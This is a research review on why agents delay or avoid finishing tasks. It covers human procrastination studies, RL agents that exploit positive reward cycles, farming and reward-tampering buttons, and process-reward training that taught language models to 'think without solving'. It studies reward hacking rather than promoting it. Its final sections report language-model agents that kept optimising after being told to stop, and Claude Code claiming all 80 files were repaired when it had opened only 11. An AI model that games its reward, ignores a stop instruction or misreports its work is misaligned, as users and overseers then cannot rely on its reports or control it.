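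Zhang and Ma measured procrastination by the average day on which a student completed each half hour of participation. This measure distinguishes a student who works steadily from one who does everything in the final week, even if both finish on the same day. After the semester, they estimated students' discount rates from choices between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. One randomly selected choice determined a real payment.

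Among 84 students, those who discounted money more steeply tended to participate later (r = 0.28). This relationship is modest, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation between students. The correlation between discounting and the day of completion was 0.21, just short of statistical significance. Attitudes to risk showed no relationship with delay.

A correlation with discounting doesn't show how discounting causes delay. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) sorted the records of 173 students from the same course into eight patterns of work. Some students finished early, some worked steadily, and some left nearly everything to the end. The researchers then simulated students who decide each week how many half-hour units to attempt, succeed at each with some probability, and earn a small reward for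 time spent on other things.

In the simulations, students with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 put off the work if they felt rewarded only at the end of the semester. Each unit of work carried a penalty of 0.3 for effort and 0.1 for lost free time. Delaying it by a week reduced the discounted penalty from 0.40 to 0.36 without delaying the reward. If students felt rewarded as soon as they completed the seven hours, the same discounting made them start early, because putting off the work would also delay the reward.

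Different assumptions changed when students did the work. If each extra unit of work in a week was much more tiring than the last, students spread the work out. A student who underestimated their own efficiency started earlier than necessary. Students could also do the work late because they were waiting for a study that looked interesting and hadn't committed to a date.

Chebolu and Dayan get long delays with an immediate reward by letting students discount future effort more steeply than future reward, with discount factors of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward. In week 0, such a student plans to start in week 2. By week 2, the best plan is to start in week 4, and the student ends up starting near the deadline. Every plan seems sensible when the student makes it, as it does for O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person.

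*A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* supports this last mechanism. In a small sample, people who discounted effort steeply were more likely to put off a task until the next day in the laboratory, and they took longer to return administrative forms from home. Their discounting of rewards did not predict either behavior. This differs from Zhang and Ma's result, perhaps because the tasks differed in when the reward came, though neither effect is strong enough to expect in every sample.

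Chebolu and Dayan compared their simulations with the data only by eye, and several mechanisms reproduced the same patterns. *Now or later* instead fits a reinforcement-learning model to the students' progress. Discounting, effort and efficacy (the chance that an attempt to work succeeds) were all important in explaining the delays. The discount factors inferred from the students' work also correlated significantly with their discount rates for money and with their self-reported impulsivity and procrastination. Because these measures are separate from the work records, the agreement suggests that the model captures a real difference between students.

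In Chebolu and Dayan's simulations, students kept earning the reward for free time after they completed the requirement. They therefore lost no future reward by finishing, so their delay didn't preserve a reward source. The simulations also provide little evidence about how anyone comes to delay, because the researchers calculated most of the policies directly instead of having the students learn them from experience.

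### How an agent learns to wait

An agent can learn to delay without planning to, because trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a reward, and waiting often does. Nobody programmed the agents in the labour games to hold out until the deadline. But an agent that worked early took on units that others might have done, while one that idled often had less left to do later.

Animals learn similar delays. Zentall (2021), in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, compares human deadlines with an experiment in which a rat gets a shock without warning unless it jumps over a barrier within, say, 20 seconds of its last jump or shock. With experience, rats tend to jump only when the interval is almost over. One explanation is that fear builds as time passes, so a late jump brings more relief than an early one and is reinforced more. Zentall suggests that relief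 at finishing just before a deadline may keep people procrastinating in the same way.

The comparison between the rat and a student who puts off an essay is imperfect, because waiting reduces the rat's work. Each jump restarts the clock, so a rat that jumps every 19 seconds makes about 190 jumps an hour, while one that jumps every 5 seconds makes 720. The student has to write the essay only once, whether early or late.

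Zentall also describes an experiment by Mazur in which pigeons took on more work to delay starting it. They could peck a key five times after 6 seconds or more times after 20 seconds, and they accepted up to 30 pecks for the 14-second delay. Free food arrived occasionally before and after the pecking but not during it, so the work interrupted a flow of reward. This comes close to preserving a reward source, but the food resumed once the pigeon had finished, and choosing the longer job made the interruption longer.

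Trial and error can also teach an agent to delay when its objective favors finishing. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 1 per step, while finishing takes five working steps in a row and then gives a reward of 1,000. Any wait in between undoes the progress. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 960 at the start and waiting forever only 100, so the optimal policy is to finish. But a learner starts with both estimates at zero. The first time it waits, it receives a reward and raises its estimate for waiting above its estimate for working.

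If the learner then follows its estimates 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses between the two options at random, it works in only 5 percent of steps. It will complete five working steps in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts, so in practice it may never learn the value of finishing.

This agent has learned from the reward for waiting to keep a reward source open, so its behaviour counts as preservation even though finishing would better serve its objective. If the bonus were 50 instead of 1,000, the agent would behave the same way, but waiting would be optimal. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by starting some episodes one step short of completion, so that the agent regularly receives the bonus. If it then also learns to finish from the usual starting point, it was delaying because it hadn't explored enough. If it has learned what the bonus is worth and still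 waits, the bonus is probably too small.

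## Experiments in which agents learned not to finish

In experiments, robots trained by hand, language models and small simulated agents have all learned to leave tasks unfinished, but for different reasons. An agent may have learned that waiting earns more reward than finishing, or it may never have learned how much reward finishing brings. Researchers can tell which if they know enough about the reward to work out the best policy and compare it with what the agent does.

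### Trainers who mostly praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents that get all their reward from a person. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). Pressing faster makes the signal stronger. The agent learns from these presses to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state, and it uses these predictions as its reward function.

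People who train agents usually reward them more than they punish them. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, about 70 percent of all signals were positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals even in the first quarter of training, when the agents generally performed worst. Knox and Stone checked older data from 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill, and found that 45 gave more positive than negative reward and one gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

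This generosity creates positive cycles, which are loops of actions that return the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Suppose a trainer presses the reward key twice when a robot steps towards the goal and the punishment key once when it steps away. A robot that steps back and forth gains 1 every two steps. At γ = 0.99, a robot standing next to the goal can expect a discounted total of about 49 from doing this forever, so the trainer would have to press the reward key 50 times on arrival to make finishing the better choice. Five presses would be enough at γ = 0.9, and the usual two would be enough at γ = 0.7.

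Earlier researchers who trained agents on human reward had nearly always used discount factors of 0.9 or lower. The one exception used 0.99, but its time steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they argue that positive cycles justify such heavy discounting.

Their first test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took the reward models of 19 trainers from an earlier study and trained new agents on each model at 15 discount factors (γ), for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, meaning the car no longer reached the top within the step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The researchers watched agents trained on five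 of the models at γ = 1, and each one kept repeating roughly the same circuit. With every model, the agent collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

At γ = 1, the mountain car agents performed well at first, for a period that varied by model, and then their performance quickly fell to the worst possible level. They had been able to complete the task and stopped doing so. OpenAI's post about the boat race left open whether its agent had ever been able to finish the race, so mountain car is the better example of agents preserving a reward source.

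However, the 19 trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, which respond only to immediate reward. The trainers might have used the keys differently if they had seen their cars going in circles. So in a second experiment, people trained each agent live, at the discount factor it was using. The agent was a simulated robot that had to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot updated its plan about 40 times per move, using its current model of the trainer's reward, so it stayed close to the optimal policy for that reward. Training ended after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

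Knox and Stone recruited ten people online for each of five discount factors and kept 42 of the 50 after discarding unusable records. The robots did worse as γ rose. Significantly fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, and fewer still at γ = 1, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. In each group, the robots that never reached the water had the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. The ratio that separated failure from success fell as γ rose.

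Some trainers seem to have noticed the problem. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and above gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3 percent, though the paper's preview of its results gives 86.6) created at least one positive cycle. These included half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward, since a single profitable loop anywhere in the grid is enough.

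### When reaching the goal no longer ends the reward

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid-world experiment as a continuing task, sending each robot that reached the water back to the start. Completing the task no longer cut off the reward, so an agent that had avoided finishing to preserve its reward source would have no reason to avoid it.

With 107 trainers, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Robots with generous trainers no longer did worse, and at discount factors up to 0.9, those that received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward were more successful. This is good evidence that the robots in the first version failed because finishing ended their reward.

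The same change can be compared more closely in mountain car, because both versions used the same 19 reward models. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, where nearly every car had been using all 400 steps, the average time to the goal fell by 153 steps. The cars were still slow, so the end of reward was not the only thing keeping them from the top.

The remaining problem is learning. In a further grid-world experiment, some robots planned only along routes they could reach from their current position, as an agent in a larger world would have to. In the continuing task, these robots took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated every cell equally. Knox and Stone suspect that praise makes familiar places look attractive, while places the robot has never considered keep their initial value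 of zero. Reaching the water would give the robot more opportunities for reward, so a robot that stays near the start for this reason has failed to learn this and isn't preserving a reward source.

Better planning can also lower an agent's success rate. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, where both the pit and the water ended the episode, the robots that planned locally succeeded more often than the near-optimal planners. Knox and Stone suspect that poor planners are less likely to find the positive cycles. If so, improving an agent's planning could make it avoid a task it used to finish.

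A high discount factor also has advantages worth keeping. Among Knox and Stone's successful robots trained on the continuing task, those with γ = 0.99 had learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a sequence of moves. When placed in ten cells off the best route, 18 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

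### What people mean by praise

Psychologists have found that the way people teach with rewards explains positive cycles better than carelessness does. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two accounts of what a teacher expects from a learner. In one, the teacher assumes that the learner will try to collect as much reward as possible. In the other, the teacher uses reward and punishment to tell the learner which actions are right. People trained a virtual animal in two experiments, first by judging isolated actions and then while the animal learned over time. Both experiments favoured the second account.

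Positive cycles help to separate the two accounts. A teacher who treats reward as an incentive should avoid creating a loop that yields net reward, because the learner will exploit it. But a teacher who uses reward to mean "yes, that was right" can praise a correct step every time it occurs, even after the learner has stepped backwards. A later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), again concludes that people teach in the second way.

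The same seems to hold for punishment. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* describes experiments in which people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones.

The trainers in the grid world were therefore probably not making a mistake by their own standards. They gave feedback on each move, and the robot treated that feedback as reward to accumulate. Teaching trainers to avoid positive cycles would mean asking them to withhold praise for correct moves, which is hard to do consistently even for someone who understands the reason.

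### Language models that think and don't solve

Developers of language models have similarly turned judgements into rewards. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, the simplest reward depends only on the final answer. But one solution can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, and the final answer gives little information about which part of the solution made the difference. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. One common response is a process reward model, a second model that scores every step of the solution.

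In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a scoring model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect. They then used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 language models. The standard method treats each score as a reward and maximises the sum. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) still give the expected sum of step rewards as the objective for step-level training.

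With the sum, the credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, discounted if γ is below 1. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores and step *w* has the lowest, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

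Suppose a model writes two sensible steps about how to approach a problem and then two wrong steps of calculation. With γ = 1 and no adjustment for the model's average performance, the credits are as follows:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thinking step | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Second thinking step | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| First calculation, wrong | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
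| Second calculation, wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The answer is wrong, but the sum makes the thinking steps more likely and the calculations less likely. If this happens often enough, the model learns to think about problems without solving them. The minimum makes every step up to and including the worst one less likely. The researchers used a smooth approximation of the minimum, which would give credits of about −0.37 for the first three steps here and −0.08 for the last.

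Models trained on the sum learned to stop at thinking. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps that named useful identities and described how to combine the results, but it never calculated anything. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

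With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3 using the step scores alone, compared with 48.3 for a version rewarded only for correct final answers. Training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent as many training steps. The scoring model was the same under both rules, so the early collapse must have come from how training assigned credit.

Using the minimum delays the problem but does not remove it. In the example, a response that stopped after the two thinking steps would have a minimum of 1.0, higher than any full solution with a weaker step. By training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone was answering with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing, because the scoring model rates each step without information about whether a solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments that relied on step scores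 alone. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems had not fixed training with the sum, but it worked well with the minimum and raised the average to 53.3.

A model that thinks without solving the problem is mostly stopping before the steps that tend to score badly, rather than preserving a source of reward. If it could calculate correctly, a full solution would earn a higher sum than the thinking steps alone. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had reported behaviour closer to preservation, in which language models could raise their reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Each repetition adds to the sum until the model gives its final answer.

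### A reward that cannot exceed 0.75

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether agents finish their task when trained on a reward with a fixed maximum. Such a reward is an obvious safeguard against positive cycles, which are dangerous because the reward from them keeps adding up. A reward with a maximum shouldn't draw an agent away from a task that is worth more.

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success is 1 minus a small deduction for the time taken, so a solution in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest routes, gives about 0.98. Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new things, to pick things up and to operate doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers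 the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening or closing a door lowers the corresponding need to zero.

The agent's total drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward at each step is the amount by which *D* falls. If the needs grow faster than the agent relieves them, the reward is negative. Over an episode of *T* steps, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

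Every term between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to the first term minus the last. Since *D* is never negative, the total cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

The same limit holds with discounting. Each later value of *D* is subtracted from the agent's total at one step and added back at the next, except the last value, which is only subtracted. Discounting gives the addition less weight than the earlier subtraction, so the total can never exceed the starting 0.75.

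An agent can still collect reward repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming, but each full loop earns no net reward. Suppose the need to pick things up grows by 1/30 per step. Ten steps after the agent satisfies it, the need is one third, and its square has added 0.11 to the drive. The agent has lost 0.11 in reward over those steps and gets it back when it picks up the key. With discounting, the agent ends up slightly behind because the losses come first.

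An agent that doesn't reach the goal can therefore collect at most 0.75. To compare this with solving the task, Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts and replayed it with the needs switched on. At growth rates up to 1/30, the discounted total was at least 0.989 in every layout. At 1/20, the needs grew so fast that the shortest route earned 0.75 or less in 35 layouts, but a route with one extra pick-up of the key earned at least 0.966 in all of them. Finishing is therefore the optimal policy in every layout tested.

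Many of the agents farmed anyway. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in groups of 20 whose members differed only in their random seeds. At the end of training, none of the 20 agents was still farming at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 were at 1/60, 9 at 1/40, and 18 at 1/30.

Farming earned the agents very little. Metoyer replayed nine farmers from an additional group with a growth rate of 1/20, and their discounted return averaged −0.94. Their best unsuccessful episode reached −0.54, far below the 0.966 they could have had in even the least favourable layout. They kept one need low by handling the key, but the other two stayed close to their maximum. Farming was still better than doing nothing, which would have left all three needs at 1 and given an undiscounted total of −2.25, compared with between −1.27 and −1.54 for the farmers.

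A setting in the learning algorithm, PPO, strongly affected how many agents farmed. PPO changes the probability of an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. In the main runs, the program rescaled the advantages within each small batch of experience. At a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 agents farmed with rescaling, and none of 60 did without it.

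Agents without rescaling could still learn to farm when farming earned more reward than finishing. Metoyer gave 20 of them a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change instead of the capped reward, with no limit on repeats. All 20 farmed, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of extra reward per episode, when reaching the goal would have earned less than 1 point. This fits the usual comparison between an ongoing reward and a completion bonus, but the farming under the capped reward does not, because finishing was the better choice there and the agents failed to learn it.

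Farming also did not last in a second task, in which the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. Early in training the agents picked up the key repeatedly, with a median peak of 28 times per episode at the fastest growth rate. By the end almost all had stopped, and all 80 agents solved the task. They may have stopped because they found the solution sooner than in DoorKey, although an experiment in DoorKey that tested this explanation gave evidence against it.

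### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer also gave some agents a button that reset all three needs to zero without a penalty. Pressing it is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the agent changes the information the program uses to calculate its reward. The maximum of 0.75 still applies. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and also solve the task, which gives a return of at least 1.46 in every layout tested.

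In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 agents with the button solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the second task, none of the 20 agents with the button succeeded, compared with all 20 without it. The agents with the button collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum reward from their needs and almost no other reward.

These agents seem to have learned hardly anything, rather than to have become addicted to the button. Their choices among the seven available actions stayed close to random. At the slower of two growth rates, they pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less often than the 14 percent expected by chance. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 19 to 27 percent. Of the 80 DoorKey agents, 79 reached the goal at some point, usually early in training. Of those, 77 did not go on to solve the task, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the route before their success declined.

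Metoyer suggests that when one action in seven resets the needs, random behaviour already keeps them low, so the agent soon gets almost all the reward they can provide. The frequent reward for relieving needs may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nobody has tested this explanation. Either way, agents that have never learned to complete the task are not holding back from completing it, so their behaviour doesn't count as preserving a reward source.

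Charging the agent for each press restored the task. The figures below are for DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/160, with 20 agents at each cost:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task | Median presses per episode | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.6 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 27.1 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 |

In a simplified version of the grid, the optimal policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The agents kept pressing and failed at penalties below that level, and all of them succeeded at about 0.1. No experiment tested penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which behaviour changes is uncertain.

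The reward for needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset it. At this growth rate, all 20 agents without the button solved DoorKey, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. Only one agent with the button solved it. Adding such a reward to help an agent learn can therefore make it less likely to solve the task than if it had only the task reward.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. Some of the failed predictions matter for anyone who wants to predict from the reward alone whether an agent will finish.

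One hypothesis was that a single number, calculated from the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the size of the reward, would determine how many agents farm. According to this formula, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 should have left at most 2 farmers out of 10, but there were still 7. Combining slower growth with a larger reward, so that the formula gave the same value as in the original setting, should have produced between 2 and 8 farmers, but it produced none. Only the prediction for changing the growth rate alone was correct. The discount factor made no visible difference to what the agents learned, although discounting is central to a theory of optimal policies.

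Another hypothesis was that agents get stuck because they start farming before they have found the goal. Metoyer tested this by starting agents in the room with the goal early in training. Of these, 10 of 20 still ended up farming, compared with 9 of 20 that always started in the usual place. An experimenter who saw agents still delaying after such help might conclude that the completion bonus was too small, but in DoorKey it was large enough. (The agents did get this help only early on, and they may have lost what they learned from it.)

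Metoyer also expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the task with a button penalty of 0.1, but more did. In the second task, Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm at the fastest growth rate, but none did. All of these results come from one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. The only settings changed were the rescaling of advantages and, in one run, the discount factor, which was lowered. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could be important for agents whose choices stayed close to random.

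### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent need not have reward as a goal. On this view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. After each batch of experience, an algorithm such as PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, which works even if nothing in the agent represents reward. So the agents in these experiments need not have wanted reward and found that they could get more of it by not finishing. An agent that has learned to circle in a lagoon might keep circling after the points had stopped.

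The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* sets out the disagreement and asks for proofs or experiments to show which algorithms these are. It describes Turner's position as the claim that the conditions under which an agent would pursue reward are too narrow to cover future, more powerful systems.

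Specifying the algorithm resolves part of the disagreement. Knox and Stone built their grid-world robot to predict its trainer's reward and choose the move that leads to the highest predicted total. In the episodic task, it avoids the water because its calculation assigns a lower value to finishing. When the researchers altered the discount factor or let the reward continue, the robot's behaviour changed much as that calculation implies.

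Metoyer's farmers fit Turner's description better. An optimal agent would have used the same reward signal to solve the task, but training on it left the farmers with a habit that earned far less. Metoyer similarly distinguishes what an ideal optimiser would do from what a standard learner does. But the result doesn't prove that the farmers lacked reward as a goal, because an agent that had reward as its goal but was bad at getting it could behave the same way. This is a realistic alternative because the farmers had small networks and could observe only a few cells around them.

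It is harder to tell what motivated the language models. The sum strengthened thinking steps even inside wrong solutions. This is the mechanism Turner describes, in which training reinforces a kind of text whether or not the model has any idea of a score. But a model that had worked out what the scoring model scores highly might also reply "Happy Birthday". Cheng and colleagues changed both the credit for each step and the quantity that training maximises, so a model with either kind of motivation should have responded to the change.

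To test whether an agent pursues reward or has only acquired a habit, researchers could give the trained agent evidence that the reward has moved, without retraining it. Retraining it under a different reward cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict that its behaviour will change. An agent that pursues reward and understands the evidence should leave the old source at once, while one that has only acquired a habit should stay until further training weakens the habit. The difference matters to designers because telling an agent that delay no longer increases its reward will help only if the agent pursues reward.

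## Task prolongation in evaluations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next, until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit. Task prolongation means that a run takes more steps than the job needs, whatever the cause. Prolongation counts as preserving a reward source only if the agent, by intent or by training, avoids finishing because finishing would reduce its reward.

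There is little direct evidence that language-model agents prolong tasks to preserve a source of reward. The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to testing this each lack an essential condition. In a harvesting test, models manage a resource but have no way to finish the task. In a waiting test, models can earn a larger reward by waiting but receive none in the meantime. Tests on programming jobs don't reward extra steps, and in some of them the agents stopped too early.

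### Other reasons for a long run

A long run may mean only that the agent can't do the task and keeps trying. An agent can also get caught in a loop, because a language model predicts how a text continues, and its own recent actions are part of that text. Or the agent may just be thorough. When researchers put Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash into a software environment and asked what the environment was for, it took 13.6 steps on average, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and sometimes as many as 80. Gemini read far more than the question required, though nobody had offered it a reward for doing so.

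Some agents keep working on a task after it has become pointless. The same two models had to get a chart's rendering time below 150 milliseconds. When they were just short of the target, the researchers told them that the project was over, the code would be deleted that night and no further work was needed. Both models often went on optimising, and Gemini did so even when a message asked it to end the task at once. This is task prolongation, but the models were working towards the target, which an agent that wanted to keep the job open would have had no reason to do.

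An agent may also misjudge its progress and keep polishing work that is already good enough, or keep making harmful changes. Evaluators cannot distinguish any of these causes from preservation of a reward source by counting steps.

### A test that separates the causes

A better test keeps the work the same and changes only the reward. The agent has a finished report and only needs to submit it, so ability hardly matters. The prompt states that the agent earns points for every step while the job is open and a bonus when it submits. Each run has a 2 percent chance of ending after every step, because with a known step limit the best plan would be to submit at the last moment. An agent that hasn't submitted when the run ends loses the bonus. This risk works like a discount factor of 0.98, so a stream of 1 point per step is worth 50 points.

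| Points per step | Bonus | After submission | Value of submitting now | Value of never submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Points stop | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | Points stop | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | Points stop | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | Points continue | 247 | 150 |

An agent that preserves a reward source should delay submission in the version of the task where it earns 3 points per step, the bonus is 100 and submitting stops the per-step points. In the other three versions, it should submit at once. An agent that is stuck in a loop or can't use the submission tool would take about the same time in all four.

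A thorough agent might check the report more carefully for a bonus of 200 than for one of 100, if it believes that the bonus depends on quality. An agent that is preserving a reward source should check less carefully for the larger bonus. An agent that misjudges its progress should ignore the points but finish sooner once it sees an accurate measure of the remaining work. For longer jobs, researchers would also have to show that the same agent finishes promptly when steps earn nothing.

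An agent told to maximise its points is only following instructions if it never submits the report. Evaluators should therefore ask for the report in the prompt and mention the points separately.

Even then, the test shows only whether the model responds to a promised reward. It can't show whether training has left the model with a habit of delay, because points promised in a prompt play no part in the model's training. To detect such a habit, researchers would have to train copies of the model under the different rewards, much as Knox and Stone did with their simulated robots.

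### Harvesting without a way to finish

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested how language models manage a resource that regrows. They used two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each ten times for 100 steps. At every step the model saw the stock, its past harvests and its past rewards, and replied with the number of units to take. If it took *h* units from a stock of $P_t$, the next stock was

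$$P_{t+1} = \min\bigl(20,\ (P_t - h + 1)^{1.1}\bigr).$$

Each unit earned 1 point, and harvests that differed from the running average by more than one unit incurred a small penalty.

Under these rules, a model scores much higher if it lets the stock grow before harvesting. In the run whose first steps are listed, the stock started at 10. A model that took nothing for two steps and then 5 units at every step would collect 490 points before penalties, and the stock would be at its maximum of 20 before each harvest. A model that took all 10 units at the start would get only one new unit per step after that, for a total of 109.

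Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then harvested too little. At the end of the listed run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, an average of 3, when it could have taken 5.

The extra units that GPT-4o mini left behind added nothing to later harvests, because the stock would have returned to 20 anyway. The full stock therefore does not show that the model was preserving it. The test also could not have revealed preservation, because no action completed a task or ended the run, and even an empty stock grew back.

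Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent actions. Their other tests also suggest this. In one test, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals. It earned less per unit as a goal's total grew and lost points when the totals were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first goal. By step 100, it earned less than 1 point for those ten units and lost 460 for the imbalance.

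In another test, the models had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. One run of GPT-4o mini ended with the second quantity 10,978 above the target, although the model had seen the growing penalty at every step. Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity, so they understood the basic task. Repetition can evidently greatly reduce a language model's reward, so a model that repeats an action for 90 steps isn't necessarily gaining anything by it.

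### Claiming a reward or waiting for a larger one

An agent that preserves a reward source has to pass up a completion bonus it could have now. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tests a related choice, whether models pass up a small reward for a larger one later. The test copies the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model either claims 1 point, which ends the episode, or waits. A model that waits to the end gets 2 points.

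The test ran 84,540 times on eight models, with varied instructions. Some prompts assigned the model an age or a craving for sweets, some showed it what other agents had done, and some required it to question itself before acting. Overall, 82.4 percent of agents waited to the end.

Bogdanov and colleagues studied when the other agents claimed the reward using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard is the chance that an agent claims the reward at a given step if it has waited until then. About 6.2 percent claimed it at the first opportunity, and the overall hazard was low after that. Some models departed from this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, for example, had a second period of higher hazard late in the episode.

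Impatience at a constant rate can explain only the earliest claims. At the start, 2 points after 20 steps are worth more than 1 point now if the discount factor γ is above about 0.966. With ten steps left, the threshold falls to about 0.933. Waiting becomes more attractive as the end approaches, so an agent with a constant discount factor would claim at the start or never. The agents that claimed later, about 11 percent of the total, must have had another reason.

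Telling a model that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), by the same team, reports on 19,200 agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Of these, 75.9 percent waited to the end, and almost all did when the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings. A test for preservation should therefore use prompts without roles like these, or it may measure how well the model plays a character.

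The models' explanations also changed over time. Among agents that gave in early, 42.6 percent mentioned an impulse or craving, compared with 16.0 percent of those that gave in late. Of the late group, 19.7 percent mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think it most likely that the models have learned how people talk about self-control, not that some internal resource runs out. For the same reason, an agent's own account of why it went on or stopped is weak evidence of the actual cause.

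Waiting in this test isn't task prolongation, because there is no work to complete and the rules reward patience. The results show that these models can usually forgo an immediate reward for a better one 20 steps later. To test whether an agent preserves a reward source, researchers could reward the agent for each step it waits and make the claim the last step of a real task.

### Agents that stop too early

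Many complaints about deployed agents are that they stop before finishing a task, not that they prolong it. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays Stuart Russell's account of a user who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and repair. The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. Reports about a single model can also conflict. Users have described Claude Opus 4.6 both as stopping before it met explicit criteria and as starting work nobody had requested.

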